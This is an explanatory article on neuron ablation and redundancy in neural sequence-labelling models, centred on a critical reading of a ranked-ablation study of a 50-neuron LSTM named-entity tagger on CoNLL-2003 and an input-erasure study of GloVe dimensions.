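# Neuron ablation and redundant information in neural sequence-labelling models

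## Recurrent taggers, neurons and what it means to remove one

Neuron ablation means switching off individual units in a trained neural network and measuring what the network then gets wrong. Biologists similarly damage known cells to learn what those cells do. Models that label words are convenient for ablation because they label each word separately, so an experimenter can count the errors for each label. Most of this research is about where a piece of information is stored, such as the fact that a word begins a person's name. It might be stored in one unit, in the joint activity of many, or in several units that could substitute for each other.

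Sequence labelling, or tagging, means assigning one label from a fixed set to each item in a sequence. The items are usually words. The labels may be parts of speech, such as noun and verb, or types of named entity, such as person and location. Since a name can run over several words, entity taggers commonly use the BIO scheme: B- marks the first word of an entity, I- marks a further word inside it, and O marks every word that belongs to no entity. With PER for "person", a short sentence looks like this:

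| Marie | Curie | studied | physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | I-PER | O | O |

CoNLL-2003, a standard data set for the task, has four entity types (person, location, organisation and miscellaneous). It therefore has nine labels, a B- label and an I- label for each type plus O.

The right label for a word depends on its surroundings. "Curie" gets I-PER here only because "Marie" comes before it; in "Curie studied physics" it would get B-PER. A tagger therefore needs some memory of what it has read. A recurrent network has one because it feeds part of its earlier result back in at each new word. *Improving Recurrent Neural Networks For Sequence Labelling* (Dinarelli and Tellier, 2016) compares designs that feed back the hidden layer, the network's internal summary of its input, with designs that feed back the labels already predicted. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) feeds back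 its hidden layer and adds a separate memory.

### From a word to a label

At each word t an LSTM updates two vectors of equal length, a memory cell C_t and a hidden state h_t:

C_t = f_t ∘ C_{t−1} + i_t ∘ C̃_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(C_t)

The sign ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector C̃_t holds candidate values for the memory, each between −1 and 1, and f_t, i_t and o_t are "gates" whose entries lie between 0 and 1. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) explains them plainly. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate i_t sets how much of the new candidate enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory passes into h_t. One entry of the memory could, for example, take a high value at "Marie", hold it while the network reads "Curie",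 and drop it at "studied".

The network computes the gates afresh at every word. For the input gate the formula is

i_t = σ(x_t U^i + h_{t−1} W^i + b_i)

where x_t is the vector for the current word, U^i, W^i and b_i are learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other two gates have the same form with weights of their own, and so does the candidate C̃_t, with tanh in place of σ. Every entry of the last hidden state can thus affect every gate at the next word.

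An output layer then turns h_t into label scores. Leaving out constant terms, the score of label j is a weighted sum over the entries of the hidden state:

s_j = W_1j h_1 + W_2j h_2 + … + W_nj h_n

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(s_j) for each label j by the sum of the exponentials over all labels. The model predicts the label with the highest score. Each product W_ij h_i is the amount that entry i adds to the score of label j at that word, and it may be negative.

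Taggers built for accuracy usually have two more parts. The first is a second LSTM that reads the sentence from the last word to the first. The model concatenates the two LSTMs' hidden states, so the label for "Paris" in "Paris Hilton" can draw on the surname that follows. The second is a conditional random field (CRF), a final layer that scores neighbouring labels together and picks the best sequence. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes it as the component better suited to dependencies between output labels. A CRF can learn, for instance, that I-PER hardly ever follows O. Both parts make ablation harder to interpret. The backward LSTM may supply the information that a removed forward neuron carried, and the CRF may use neighbouring labels to correct a word's label even when the word's own scores are wrong. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, left both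 out of their 50-neuron entity tagger because they wanted to understand the LSTM rather than get the best score.

A neuron here is one entry of h_t, but usage varies. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) count a single dimension of the output of any network component as a neuron, and list "features", "experts" and "units" as other names for it. "Cell" is ambiguous, because Xin and colleagues label their plots with the number of "ablated cells" and mean entries of h_t, while in the equations above the cell is C_t.

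### Two ways to remove a neuron

To remove neuron i, an experimenter usually sets h_i to zero in a trained model and leaves all the weights unchanged. This does not specify which parts of the network receive the zero.

The neuron's value can be set to zero in the input to the output layer only. The recurrence still receives the true value, so every other neuron behaves as before. The score of label j falls by exactly W_ij h_i, which can be calculated directly at each word.

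The experimenter can instead zero h_i at every step before anything else uses it. The gates and candidates at the next word then lose it too, so the other neurons take on different values, and the effects can continue through the rest of the sentence. The experimenter has to run the model to find the result, because it can't be calculated from the output weights. The update rule still carries the memory entry C_i forward from its own past, but in the LSTM defined above C_i affects the rest of the network only through h_i, so this version removes the neuron completely.

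In a tagger with one layer and one direction, the two operations give the same result on the first word of a sentence but can differ from the second word on. Suppose that a neuron responds strongly to "Marie", has output weights close to zero, and matters only because the gates at the next step use its value to detect that a name has begun. Zeroing the neuron only in the input to the output layer would change nothing. Zeroing it in the recurrence as well might change the tag of "Curie" from I-PER to B-PER. A null result from the output-only version is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron does for later words. Xin and colleagues define ablation as setting h_i at step t to 0, which fits either operation.

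Zero is only one of the values that can replace a neuron's output in an ablation, and the choice can matter a lot. A neuron that stays near 0.8 on every word gives the output layer a nearly constant input, and zeroing it removes that constant along with any information the neuron carries. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroed 12 neurons in a small transformer language model and cut the right answer's lead over its rival by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing.

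### Four tests

In single-neuron ablation, researchers remove one neuron, measure performance, and restore the neuron before removing the next. A model with 50 neurons needs 50 runs, which take little compute. Testing groups can take far more, because 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs and more than 10^15 subsets. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the groups that matter by ablation is an NP-hard problem, for which no known method stays fast as the number of neurons grows. Yavuz could test every subset only because 12 neurons have just 4,096.

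Ranked ablation is the usual compromise. The experimenter first gives each neuron an importance score, then removes neurons one after another in that order without putting any back, and records performance after each removal. If the ranking is any good, performance should fall faster than it does when the neurons go in random order. The procedure visits 50 subsets out of that enormous number, and which 50 depends on the ranking. A neuron removed tenth shows its effect in a network that has already lost nine others, and the effect might have been quite different had it gone first. (Shapley values, which average over orders of removal, are one response to this.)

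The other two tests examine the neurons that remain. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) applied both to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from an existing model's activations. The masking test kept a chosen percentage of the neurons, from the top or the bottom of a ranking, set the rest to zero in the test data, and ran the probe without retraining it. The retraining test trained a new probe on the chosen neurons alone, and this probe could regain much of the performance. Neither test changes the underlying model, since the neurons are set to zero only in the probe's input.

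Masking and retraining measure different things, though people confuse them. Masking tests whether the old weights still work with part of their input missing, while retraining tests whether the remaining neurons hold enough information for some new set of weights to work. A model can therefore fail the masking test and pass the retraining test. Retraining shows that a classifier can extract the information, although a classifier with enough freedom may partly learn the task from its training examples. It does not show that the original model used those neurons for the task.

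### What "redundant" can mean

Papers call a neuron redundant for at least three reasons: other neurons carry the same information, performance survives the neuron's removal, or the neuron is irrelevant to the task. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) openly use the word for all three, treating high similarity between neurons as redundancy and also removing neurons to check whether accuracy holds. This broad usage is reasonable for their purpose of making models more efficient, because all such neurons can be removed, but it is less helpful for finding where information is located in a model.

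A tagger may have a neuron that tracks sentence length but is no use for finding names. Removing it would not hurt performance, even if no other part of the model held the same information. An ablation that leaves performance intact therefore isn't enough to show whether the neuron's information is stored elsewhere or is irrelevant to the task.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, where a network needs a neuron whose information is available elsewhere. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019), a study of image classifiers and other feed-forward networks, distinguishes "prunable" units, which can be removed without significantly changing the output, from "redundant" units, whose activity is a linear combination of the activity of others. It proves by construction that a network can have either kind without the other. For example, if two neurons are exact copies, both with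 activity 1, output weights of 6 and −4 give a required output of 6 − 4 = 2. Removing the neuron with weight −4 changes the output to 6, and removing the other changes it to −4. The network cannot lose either neuron without retraining, even though each one's information is fully available from its copy. Conversely, a neuron is prunable but not redundant if its output weight is zero and no linear combination of the other neurons reproduces its activity.

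The term "redundancy" is clearest when it means that the information in one neuron can also be obtained from others. Performance that survives a neuron's removal is one possible sign of redundancy in this sense, which is different from irrelevance. Information can also be distributed across neurons without being redundant. Suppose that one neuron holds a signal plus a large random disturbance and a second neuron holds only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, but neither neuron is much use alone.

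### Three neurons and one label

For example, suppose three neurons each have the value 0.5 on the first word of a person's name and 0 on every other word. Each has an output weight of 4 for the label B-PER and 0 for the label O, so on "Marie" each adds 2 to the B-PER score. The O score is always 3.5, and the other seven labels score too low to matter. The probabilities below come from applying softmax to the B-PER and O scores.

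| Change to the network | Score of B-PER | Score of O | Label for "Marie" | Probability of B-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.5 | B-PER | 0.92 |
| Any one neuron removed | 4 | 3.5 | B-PER | 0.62 |
| Any two removed | 2 | 3.5 | O | 0.18 |
| Two removed, last neuron's weight doubled | 4 | 3.5 | B-PER | 0.62 |

Removing any one of the three neurons leaves the label and the accuracy unchanged, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that none of them matters for B-PER. Yet the network finds the name only because of the three together. Philosophers of causation study a related problem called overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough by itself, as when two rocks shatter a bottle at the same time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks and argues that redundancy is very common there, because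 the neurons of a layer act simultaneously and some of them are likely to have similar effects. This tagger is slightly different because it needs any two of the three neurons rather than just one, but removing one at a time still fails to show that they matter.

The effect of the first removal is missed partly because the experiment measures accuracy. The probability of B-PER drops from 0.92 to 0.62 on that removal, so an experimenter who recorded scores or probabilities would have noticed it at once. Recording them helps in this case because the neurons' contributions simply add up. It would not help in what the same paper calls preemption, where a second neuron becomes active only after the first is removed, because the backup has no visible effect until then.

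The last two rows of the table show that removing neurons can change a label without removing the information behind it. With two neurons gone, the label for "Marie" changes to O, but the remaining neuron still has an activation of 0.5 on words that begin a name and 0 on all others, so it detects them as well as the three neurons did together. The label changes because the remaining neuron's weight of 4 was suited to a sum of three terms. Raising the weight to 8 restores the label without affecting other words, since the neuron's activation on them is 0. This is a small example of the masking test failing where the retraining test succeeds.

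It matters that the repair doesn't cause other words to be mislabelled. If the surviving neuron had output 0.5 for every word, doubling its weight would still have corrected the label for "Marie", but the model would also have labelled "studied" and "physics" B-PER. Recovery after retraining is evidence of remaining information only if the model is scored on words of every label, including words that weren't used in retraining.

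### Dropout

Many networks are trained with dropout, a kind of ablation that sets randomly chosen activations to zero, with a new random choice each time, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. The common version sets each activation to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p) to keep the average total the same. After training, dropout is turned off and all neurons take part.

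The three-neuron example shows why this should spread information. Let p be one half, hold the score of O at 3.5, and compare two networks that both give B-PER a score of 6 when no neurons are dropped. In the first, a single neuron supplies all 6. During training it contributes 12 half the time and 0 the other half, and the network mislabels "Marie" whenever it contributes 0. In the second, three neurons supply 2 each, and each contributes 4 when it is kept. One remaining neuron is enough to beat 3.5, so the network fails only when all three are dropped, which happens one time in eight. Training penalises errors, so it favours the second arrangement.

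More generally, if neuron i normally contributes c_i to a score, dropout gives that score a variance of p/(1−p) times the sum of the squares c_i². For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all contributions are equal, and it shrinks as more neurons share the total. Dropout therefore favours redundancy in the strict sense, since each neuron must carry the signal by itself in case the others are missing. This redundancy is limited when a network has few neurons and many things to represent, because every copy takes up space that the network could have used for something else.

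Sajjad and colleagues list dropout among the training choices that lead a model to distribute knowledge. They cite a comparison on GloVe word vectors in which neurons specialised for word frequency appeared without dropout, while the version with dropout held the information more redundantly. But dropout cannot be the whole explanation for redundancy. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths with no explicit regularisation, hence no dropout, and still found many units that they could remove or reconstruct from others. Which of these two groups grew with width depended on how they set the random starting weights.

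A tagger trained with dropout should tolerate the ablation of a neuron, because it was trained with neurons missing, so finding such tolerance is unsurprising. However, if dropout acted only on the copy of h_t that goes to the output layer, the network was trained to handle missing neurons there but not in the recurrence. Dropout also scales up the activations of the remaining neurons, which ablation usually does not, so a masking test that keeps a tenth of the neurons gives the output layer inputs unlike any it received in training.

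## Removing ranked neurons from a named-entity tagger

Xin and colleagues took their method from research on roundworms, in which biologists find the neurons that respond to a stimulus, disable them, and see whether the animal still reacts. They first scored each of the tagger's neurons for each label, using the trained weights and the neuron's activations. They then removed neurons in order of score to see whether performance on the expected label fell.

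They deliberately kept the tagger small, with a single LSTM layer of 50 neurons that read each sentence from left to right and a softmax output layer. They trained it for 10 passes through the CoNLL-2003 training set, with nine BIO labels, and kept the version that did best on the development set, which is data set aside for such choices. Its F1 score was 86.4. F1 combines precision, the share of the entities a system reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the real entities that it finds. In the original competition, an entity counted as correct only if it matched exactly. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by the organisers Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder (2003), reports that the best of 16 systems scored 88.76 on the English test set and the only LSTM scored 60.15.

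For comparison, Xin and colleagues cite a score of 89.5 for a bidirectional LSTM with a conditional random field (CRF) from the same toolkit. That score is not very comparable with the small tagger's. It comes from *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Neural Sequence Labeling* (Yang, Liang and Zhang, 2018) and is the best of five runs on the test set, by a model with 200 hidden units and a finer scheme of 17 labels. Without the CRF, their best run scored 88.57. The small tagger is weaker than a standard one, but it is accurate enough for its neurons to be worth studying.

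### Scoring a neuron for a label

The score starts from the amount that neuron i adds to the score of label j at word t, u_ij(t) = W_ij h_i(t), which Xin and colleagues call the neuron's contribution. The sensitivity of neuron i to label j, here S_ij, is a difference between two averages:

S_ij = (mean of u_ij over words that the model labels j) − (mean of u_ij over all other words)

Because the weight is the same at every word, sensitivity equals the weight multiplied by the difference in mean activation. For example, if a neuron has a weight of 1.5 for B-MISC, a mean activation of 0.8 on words that the model labels B-MISC, and a mean of 0.1 on the rest, its sensitivity is 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.05. Raising a label's score by 1.05 multiplies its odds against any other label by about 2.9, because softmax exponentiates the scores.

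A neuron with the same mean activation on both groups of words gets a sensitivity of zero, however large its weight. A neuron with a negative weight can get a positive sensitivity if its mean activation is lower on the label's words than on the other words. The groups depend on the labels the model predicts, whether or not they are correct, so the score reflects what drives the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

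Xin and colleagues calculated all 450 sensitivities on the development set. Five of the 50 neurons show the range of patterns:

| Label | Neuron 7 | Neuron 10 | Neuron 17 | Neuron 28 | Neuron 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| I-PER | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B-LOC | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| I-LOC | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.71 | 0.26 |
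| B-ORG | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| I-ORG | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| B-MISC | −0.08 | 1.05 | −0.01 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| I-MISC | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.00 |
| O | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.60 |

Neuron 10 responds to B-MISC alone, neuron 17 to B-LOC and I-MISC, and neuron 7 to almost nothing. Neuron 10 is one of the clearest specialists in the model, but B-MISC also depends on other neurons. Three of them have higher sensitivities for B-MISC than neuron 10 does, and the highest is neuron 34's, at 1.39.

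At an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5, only 11 of the 50 neurons are specialists like neuron 10, sensitive to exactly one label. Another 25 are sensitive to two or more labels, and 14 to none. Neuron 28 passes the cut-off for six labels and ranks first for three of them. Xin and colleagues conclude that several neurons, though not all, carry the information for each label, and the table fits this better than the idea of one neuron per label.

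### Removing neurons in order

The sensitivities give each label its own ranking of the neurons. To test the rankings, Xin and colleagues removed neurons in ranked order for four labels, paired as B-PER with B-MISC and B-LOC with I-ORG, and plotted test-set accuracy over the first 25 removals. Each plot has one curve for each label in the pair, one for the other labels combined, and one for all words.

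In all four experiments, accuracy on the target label fell much faster than accuracy on the other labels, while overall accuracy stayed nearly level. The paper has no table of the values, but the vertical axes of its graphs give a rough idea of the size of the falls. They extend to a loss of 0.8 for B-PER and B-LOC and 0.6 for B-MISC and I-ORG. The paper also doesn't define accuracy on a single label, which is probably the share of words with that true label that the model tags correctly.

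The ranking came from the development set and the accuracy from the test set, which strengthens the experiment. According to Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, the development articles date from August 1996 and the test articles from December. The rankings therefore carried over to news from a few months later.

B-LOC and I-ORG share neuron 38, which ranks seventh for B-LOC and fourth for I-ORG. When Xin and colleagues removed it as the seventh neuron in the B-LOC order, accuracy on both labels dropped. Removing it as the fourth neuron in the I-ORG order had a similar but smaller effect on B-LOC, which they attributed to its lower rank for that label. They did not remove neuron 38 alone, so both results describe its effect after other neurons had been removed.

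They also suggest that B-PER and B-MISC interfered with each other less than B-LOC and I-ORG did because their top neurons overlap less. Their full rankings give little support to this. In their top tens, B-PER and B-MISC share only neuron 29, and B-LOC and I-ORG share only neuron 38. Neuron 29 has sensitivities of 0.65 for B-PER and 0.81 for B-MISC, similar to neuron 38's 0.67 and 0.73. Among the top 25, B-LOC and I-ORG share 11 neurons and the other pair shares 10. If the interference did differ, the cause may be which neurons had already been removed, or how small the margin was by which the affected words had been labelled correctly. By the same scores, removals later in the B-LOC order should have affected I-ORG more, because the twelfth and thirteenth were neurons 28 and 44, the two ranked highest for I-ORG.

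The combined curve for the other labels could also hide large drops for individual labels. The I-ORG order begins with neuron 28, which is even more sensitive to I-LOC and I-MISC than to I-ORG, so performance on those two labels may have fallen as much as on I-ORG.

### Why overall accuracy hardly moved

The curve for all words is level in large part because of how often each label occurs, though Xin and colleagues take it as a sign that overall performance is robust. Overall accuracy is the share of all words that the model labels correctly, and most words in CoNLL-2003 are O. Nemoto, Kitada and Iyatomi (2024), in *Majority or Minority*, counted 248,818 O words and 53,993 entity words, which makes O about 82% of the data. *Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks* (2019) gives 170,000 and 34,000, or about 83%. A tagger that labelled every word O would be right on about 82% of words without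 finding any entities.

The targeted labels are rare. Under the BIO scheme every entity has exactly one B- word, so the entity counts that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder published also give the number of B- words. The test set has 46,435 words.

| Label | Words in test set | Share of all words | Overall loss if accuracy on this label falls by 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | 1,617 | 3.5% | 2.8 points |
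| B-LOC | 1,668 | 3.6% | 2.9 points |
| B-MISC | 702 | 1.5% | 1.2 points |

The four I- labels together make up roughly 6% of the data set, so I-ORG could not have moved the overall figure much either. A loss of three points looks almost flat on an axis that extends to a loss of 80. The overall curve would therefore have been nearly level even if performance on the target label had collapsed, provided that performance on O did not fall much.

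The first 25 neurons removed in the B-LOC order include eight of the ten most sensitive to O, among them the top six. Together, the 25 account for about four fifths of O's total sensitivity. If overall accuracy did stay nearly level up to that point, as Xin and colleagues report, the tagger kept recognising ordinary words after losing most of the neurons that the score associates with O. A ten-point fall in accuracy on O words would have lowered overall accuracy by about eight points.

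Redundancy is one possible explanation. Another is that some of these neurons affect O only on names. Suppose a neuron has a weight of −2 for O and an activation of 0.8 on names and 0 on ordinary words. Its sensitivity to O is −2 × (0 − 0.8) = 1.6, which would put it among the highest in the model. But it only lowers the score of O on names, so that an entity label can win. Removing it changes nothing on ordinary words and makes names more likely to be tagged O. The published table gives only sensitivities, without the weights and activations behind them, so it can't show how many neurons are like this.

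Training on unbalanced data may also help the tagger stay accurate after neurons are removed. Nemoto and colleagues describe how the imbalance leads taggers to label entity words as O, and a damaged tagger that defaults to O keeps most of its accuracy. Dropout may have contributed too. Xin and colleagues left the toolkit's dropout rate unchanged, and Yang and colleagues list it as 0.5. If dropout was applied to the hidden state, the tagger trained with an average of 25 of its 50 neurons missing, which is the largest number removed in the plots. But the experiment removed targeted neurons rather than random ones, so dropout would not have fully prepared the tagger for their loss.

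An average that gives each label equal weight would have been more informative. If accuracy on B-MISC fell by 60 points and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, while the equal-weight average would fall by 6.7. Nemoto and colleagues use an equal-weight average of F1 scores for their own taggers. Entity F1, which Xin and colleagues reported for the intact model, would also have been more informative, since correctly labelled O words don't count towards it.

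Overall accuracy would hide more damage to a B- label in text with fewer entities. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) collected a test set from December 2020 news that was about as long as the original CoNLL-2003 test set but contained 4,007 entities instead of 5,648. They attribute the difference mainly to tables of sports results in the 1996 news. These tables also make it harder to tell what a neuron detects. A typical entry gives an athlete's name followed by a country in brackets, so a neuron could help with B-LOC by responding to an opening bracket after a name, and have little to do with places.

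### How far the removals confirm the scores

How independently the ablation tests the damage predicted by the score depends on where the neuron's value is set to zero. Xin and colleagues' footnote defining ablation doesn't specify whether the zero also enters the recurrence, and the paper doesn't link to their code. They adapted the *NCRF++* toolkit, but its documentation, by the GitHub user jiesutd, doesn't describe an ablation function. The toolkit runs on PyTorch, whose standard LSTM routine processes a whole sentence before returning all the hidden states. Zeros are easiest to insert after that call, where they would not reach the recurrence. This makes it more likely that the ablation changed only the LSTM's output, but that is still a guess.

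If the zeros reached only the output layer, much of the result follows by arithmetic. Adding up a label's sensitivities over all 50 neurons gives the difference between its mean score on the words the model labels with it and its mean score on other words. This total can be called the label's score gap. Removing a set of neurons reduces the gap by exactly the sum of their sensitivities, as long as the words stay in their original groups. The effect of a ranked ablation on the gap is therefore known before anyone removes a neuron. Adding up the published sensitivities for B-PER and B-MISC gives these results:

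| Ten neurons removed | Share of B-PER's gap lost | Share of B-MISC's gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for B-PER | 73% | 11% |
| Top ten for B-MISC | 9% | 83% |
| Ten random neurons, on average | 20% | 20% |

A label that lost about three quarters of its score gap was very unlikely to keep its accuracy. The ablation also shows that these differences in average scores were large enough to change many predicted labels, and that they carried over to the test set. This is useful, but it is not independent evidence that the neurons do what the scores imply. If the zeroed activations were fed back into the recurrence, the experiment tested more, because the remaining neurons' activations would also have changed and adding up sensitivities could not have predicted the outcome.

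The paper's plots have no random-order baseline, so a reader can't tell how quickly B-PER would fall if the experimenters removed arbitrary neurons. The last row of the table partly fills this gap. The paired design also helps, because if B-PER were simply a fragile label, it would also have fallen fastest in the B-MISC order, and it did not. A random order would still be useful for the accuracy curves, as would a simpler ranking, such as by output weight size alone. Xin and colleagues do not show that their score does better than such a ranking.

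Xin and colleagues write in their abstract that dropping "an arbitrary neuron" has little effect on overall accuracy. This is probably true, because O makes up most of the data, but the paper reports no series of single-neuron removals. It removes one neuron from an intact model only in the first step of each ranked ablation. Those steps cover neurons 11, 34, 45 and 28, which are not arbitrary because they were selected by rank.

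Removing neurons with equal sensitivities can also have different effects. Suppose that one neuron contributes 1.2 to B-MISC on B-MISC words and 0.15 elsewhere, while another contributes 0 on B-MISC words and −1.05 elsewhere. Both have a sensitivity of 1.05. Removing the first lowers the B-MISC score on words that should have that label, so the tagger misses some of them. Removing the second doesn't change the score on those words but raises it on all the others, which leads to false positives. If accuracy on a label means the share of its true words that the tagger labels correctly, the B-MISC curve would reflect the missed words but not the false positives.

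Label imbalance affects the score as well as the accuracy. For B-MISC, "all other words" make up more than 98% of the data, and about five sixths of those words are labelled O. The sensitivity therefore mostly measures how well a neuron separates miscellaneous names from ordinary words. A neuron might do that well without separating miscellaneous names from persons or locations.

The score also omits a neuron's effects through the recurrence. Neurons 7 and 24 have sensitivities below 0.2 for every label. They may be idle, or they may supply the gates with information about earlier words, like the neuron in the first section that mattered for "Curie" only by responding to "Marie". Xin and colleagues left removing such neurons to future work. The experiment would be simple, and informative if the zeroed activations were fed back into the recurrence.

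The output layer was not retrained after the neurons were removed, so the fall in accuracy on B-PER, the tag for the first token of a person's name, does not show whether the remaining neurons still held information about people's names.

### Other training runs and other taggers

All the removals come from one trained model. Xin and colleagues trained three more with the same design and different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices, but they compared only the sensitivities of the four models. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so neuron 10 in one model has no special relation to neuron 10 in another, and comparing them directly would be meaningless. Instead, for every pair of labels in each model, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of 50 sensitivities, which does not depend on the order of the neurons.

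Four patterns recurred in all four models:

- The B- and I- labels of the same entity type generally had a positive correlation, so neurons sensitive to B-PER tended to be sensitive to I-PER.
- I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC had positive correlations with one another.
- The B- label of one type and the I- label of another generally had a negative correlation.
- O had a negative correlation with every I- label.

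They speculate that the neurons carry at least two kinds of information. One is a rough entity type that separates persons, other names and ordinary words. In the model they ablated, neurons 9, 11, 13 and 44 all have sensitivities above 0.7 for both B-PER and I-PER, which fits this idea. The other is the position of entity boundaries. After a word labelled O, the next label can be O or a B- label but never an I- label, so evidence that a name has already begun should favour the I- labels over O. Neuron 28 looks like a mixture of the two, since it has sensitivities of at least 1.48 for three I- labels and −0.04 for O but is barely sensitive to I-PER.

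Removing neurons could have tested this interpretation. If neuron 28 signals that a name has already begun, the tagger without it should confuse I-ORG with B-ORG or O. If the neuron signals the entity type, the tagger should confuse I-ORG with the I- label of another type. Xin and colleagues report how often labels were wrong but not which labels replaced them. The correlations show that similar relations between labels emerge from different starting points, but not that every run produces a specialized neuron like neuron 10 or that ranked removal would have the same effects in the other three models.

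No one appears to have published a replication of the ranked ablation on a bidirectional or CRF tagger. *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network* (2017) examined bidirectional entity taggers by erasing words from the input. This tests how much a tagger relies on context, but doesn't show which neurons hold the information. The sensitivity score would need little change for a bidirectional tagger, since the output layer would receive the neurons of both LSTMs. With a CRF, a word's label would no longer depend only on the contributions of the neurons at that word. In the word-only taggers that Yang and colleagues tested, adding a CRF raised mean F1 from 88.49 to 89.31. The gain is small for an intact tagger, but a CRF might help more after an ablation, when the scores of individual words are less reliable.

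## Erasing dimensions in taggers that read a window of words

Xin and colleagues did not retrain their tagger after removing neurons, so we can't tell from their results whether the remaining neurons held the same information. Three years earlier, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, had removed parts of a tagger's input and then retrained the tagger without them. Their taggers were feedforward rather than recurrent. They labelled each word from a fixed window of text, and nothing they calculated for one word affected the next.

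The window covered five words, each represented by a vector of 50 numbers, so the network took 250 numbers as input. It had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The word vectors were pretrained with word2vec or GloVe, which both learn a word's vector from the words that appear near it. According to Stanford NLP's *GloVe* page, GloVe starts from a table of how often words occur together and fits the vectors so that the dot product of any two reflects how likely those words are to co-occur.

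Li and colleagues trained taggers for parts of speech (45 tags), for named entities on CoNLL-2003, and for chunking, which marks where phrases such as noun phrases begin and continue. They also trained networks to predict the prefix, suffix, sentiment, length and frequency of single words without context. The frequency task is the most useful for interpreting the tagging results.

Most of their ablations set one input dimension, one of the 50 numbers in a word's vector, to zero. They give each dimension a single score, so they presumably zeroed it in all five words of the window at once.

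### The importance score

The score compares how well the network predicts the correct label with and without the dimension. For an example e, let S(e) be −log P(correct label), which is 0 when the network is certain of the right answer and grows as the probability falls. Let S(e, ¬d) be the same quantity after dimension d is set to zero. The importance of d is the average relative increase:

I(d) = mean over examples of [S(e, ¬d) − S(e)] / S(e)

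Li and colleagues print the subtraction in the reverse order, which would give harmful erasures a negative score. In their tables, however, they treat harm as positive and explain negative scores as cases where the erasure improves the prediction. The range of scores also supports the version above. S cannot be negative, so that version cannot give a score below −1, and the lowest score in their tables is −0.93.

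If erasing a dimension lowers the probability of the correct tag from 0.9 to 0.5, S rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the dimension's importance for that word is 5.6. In the earlier example, removing one of the three name-detecting neurons left accuracy unchanged, yet that neuron's importance is about 5.

A relative score gives a lot of weight to words that the network was already sure about. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 has an importance of 9.5, although the label stays the same. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 probably changes the label, but its importance is only 2.3. A dimension can therefore get a high average score mainly by making the network slightly less certain of easy words.

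### Removing the dominant dimensions

With word2vec vectors, some dimensions mattered more than others, but none stood out across all the tasks. Part-of-speech tagging and chunking both depended on dimension 34, while entity tagging and the prefix and suffix tasks depended on dimensions 4 and 31.

With GloVe vectors, one dimension dominated almost every task. It was also number 31, but this is a coincidence because the two sets of vectors are numbered independently. When Li and colleagues deleted dimension 31 and retrained the networks on the other 49, dimension 26 dominated. After they deleted that as well and retrained on the remaining 48, importance spread over most of the dimensions.

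After either deletion, accuracy on all three tagging tasks was at least as high as with all 50 dimensions. The table gives the results on test data. Its last column shows the error in predicting the logarithm of a word's frequency, where lower is better.

| Input and training | Parts of speech | Entities | Chunking | Frequency error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all 50 dimensions | 91.2% | 95.4% | 92.1% | 0.349 |
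| GloVe without 31, retrained | 91.5% | 95.4% | 92.1% | 0.355 |
| GloVe without 31 and 26, retrained | 91.4% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 0.413 |
| GloVe, all 50, with dropout | 85.7% | 95.3% | 90.7% | 0.861 |
| word2vec, all 50 dimensions | 91.1% | 95.4% | 91.8% | 1.059 |
| word2vec, all 50, with dropout | 88.9% | 95.2% | 89.3% | 1.486 |

The small differences in tagging accuracy between the first three rows may just be variation between training runs, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs. The part-of-speech column is better evidence than the entity column, because words tagged O dominate entity accuracy.

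### Why these two dimensions stood out

Dimensions 31 and 26 both track how common a word is. Li and colleagues found that, in a straight-line fit, word frequency accounts for 55% of the variation in the size of dimension 31's values (R² = 0.55) and 27% for dimension 26 (R² = 0.27). They suggest that word2vec has no such dimensions because its training skips many occurrences of common words. The table is consistent with this, since the frequency error is three times as large with word2vec vectors as with GloVe.

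Lee, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Less is More*, found the same dimension with a different method. They tested whether the values in each GloVe dimension followed a normal distribution. In the 50-dimensional vectors from Wikipedia and the Gigaword news collection, their rule selected only dimension 31. Deleting it brought the vectors closer to human ratings of word similarity on all six sets of ratings they used. On one set, the rank correlation rose from 0.503 to 0.582. They ended by asking what such dimensions meant, and word frequency seems to be a good part of the answer.

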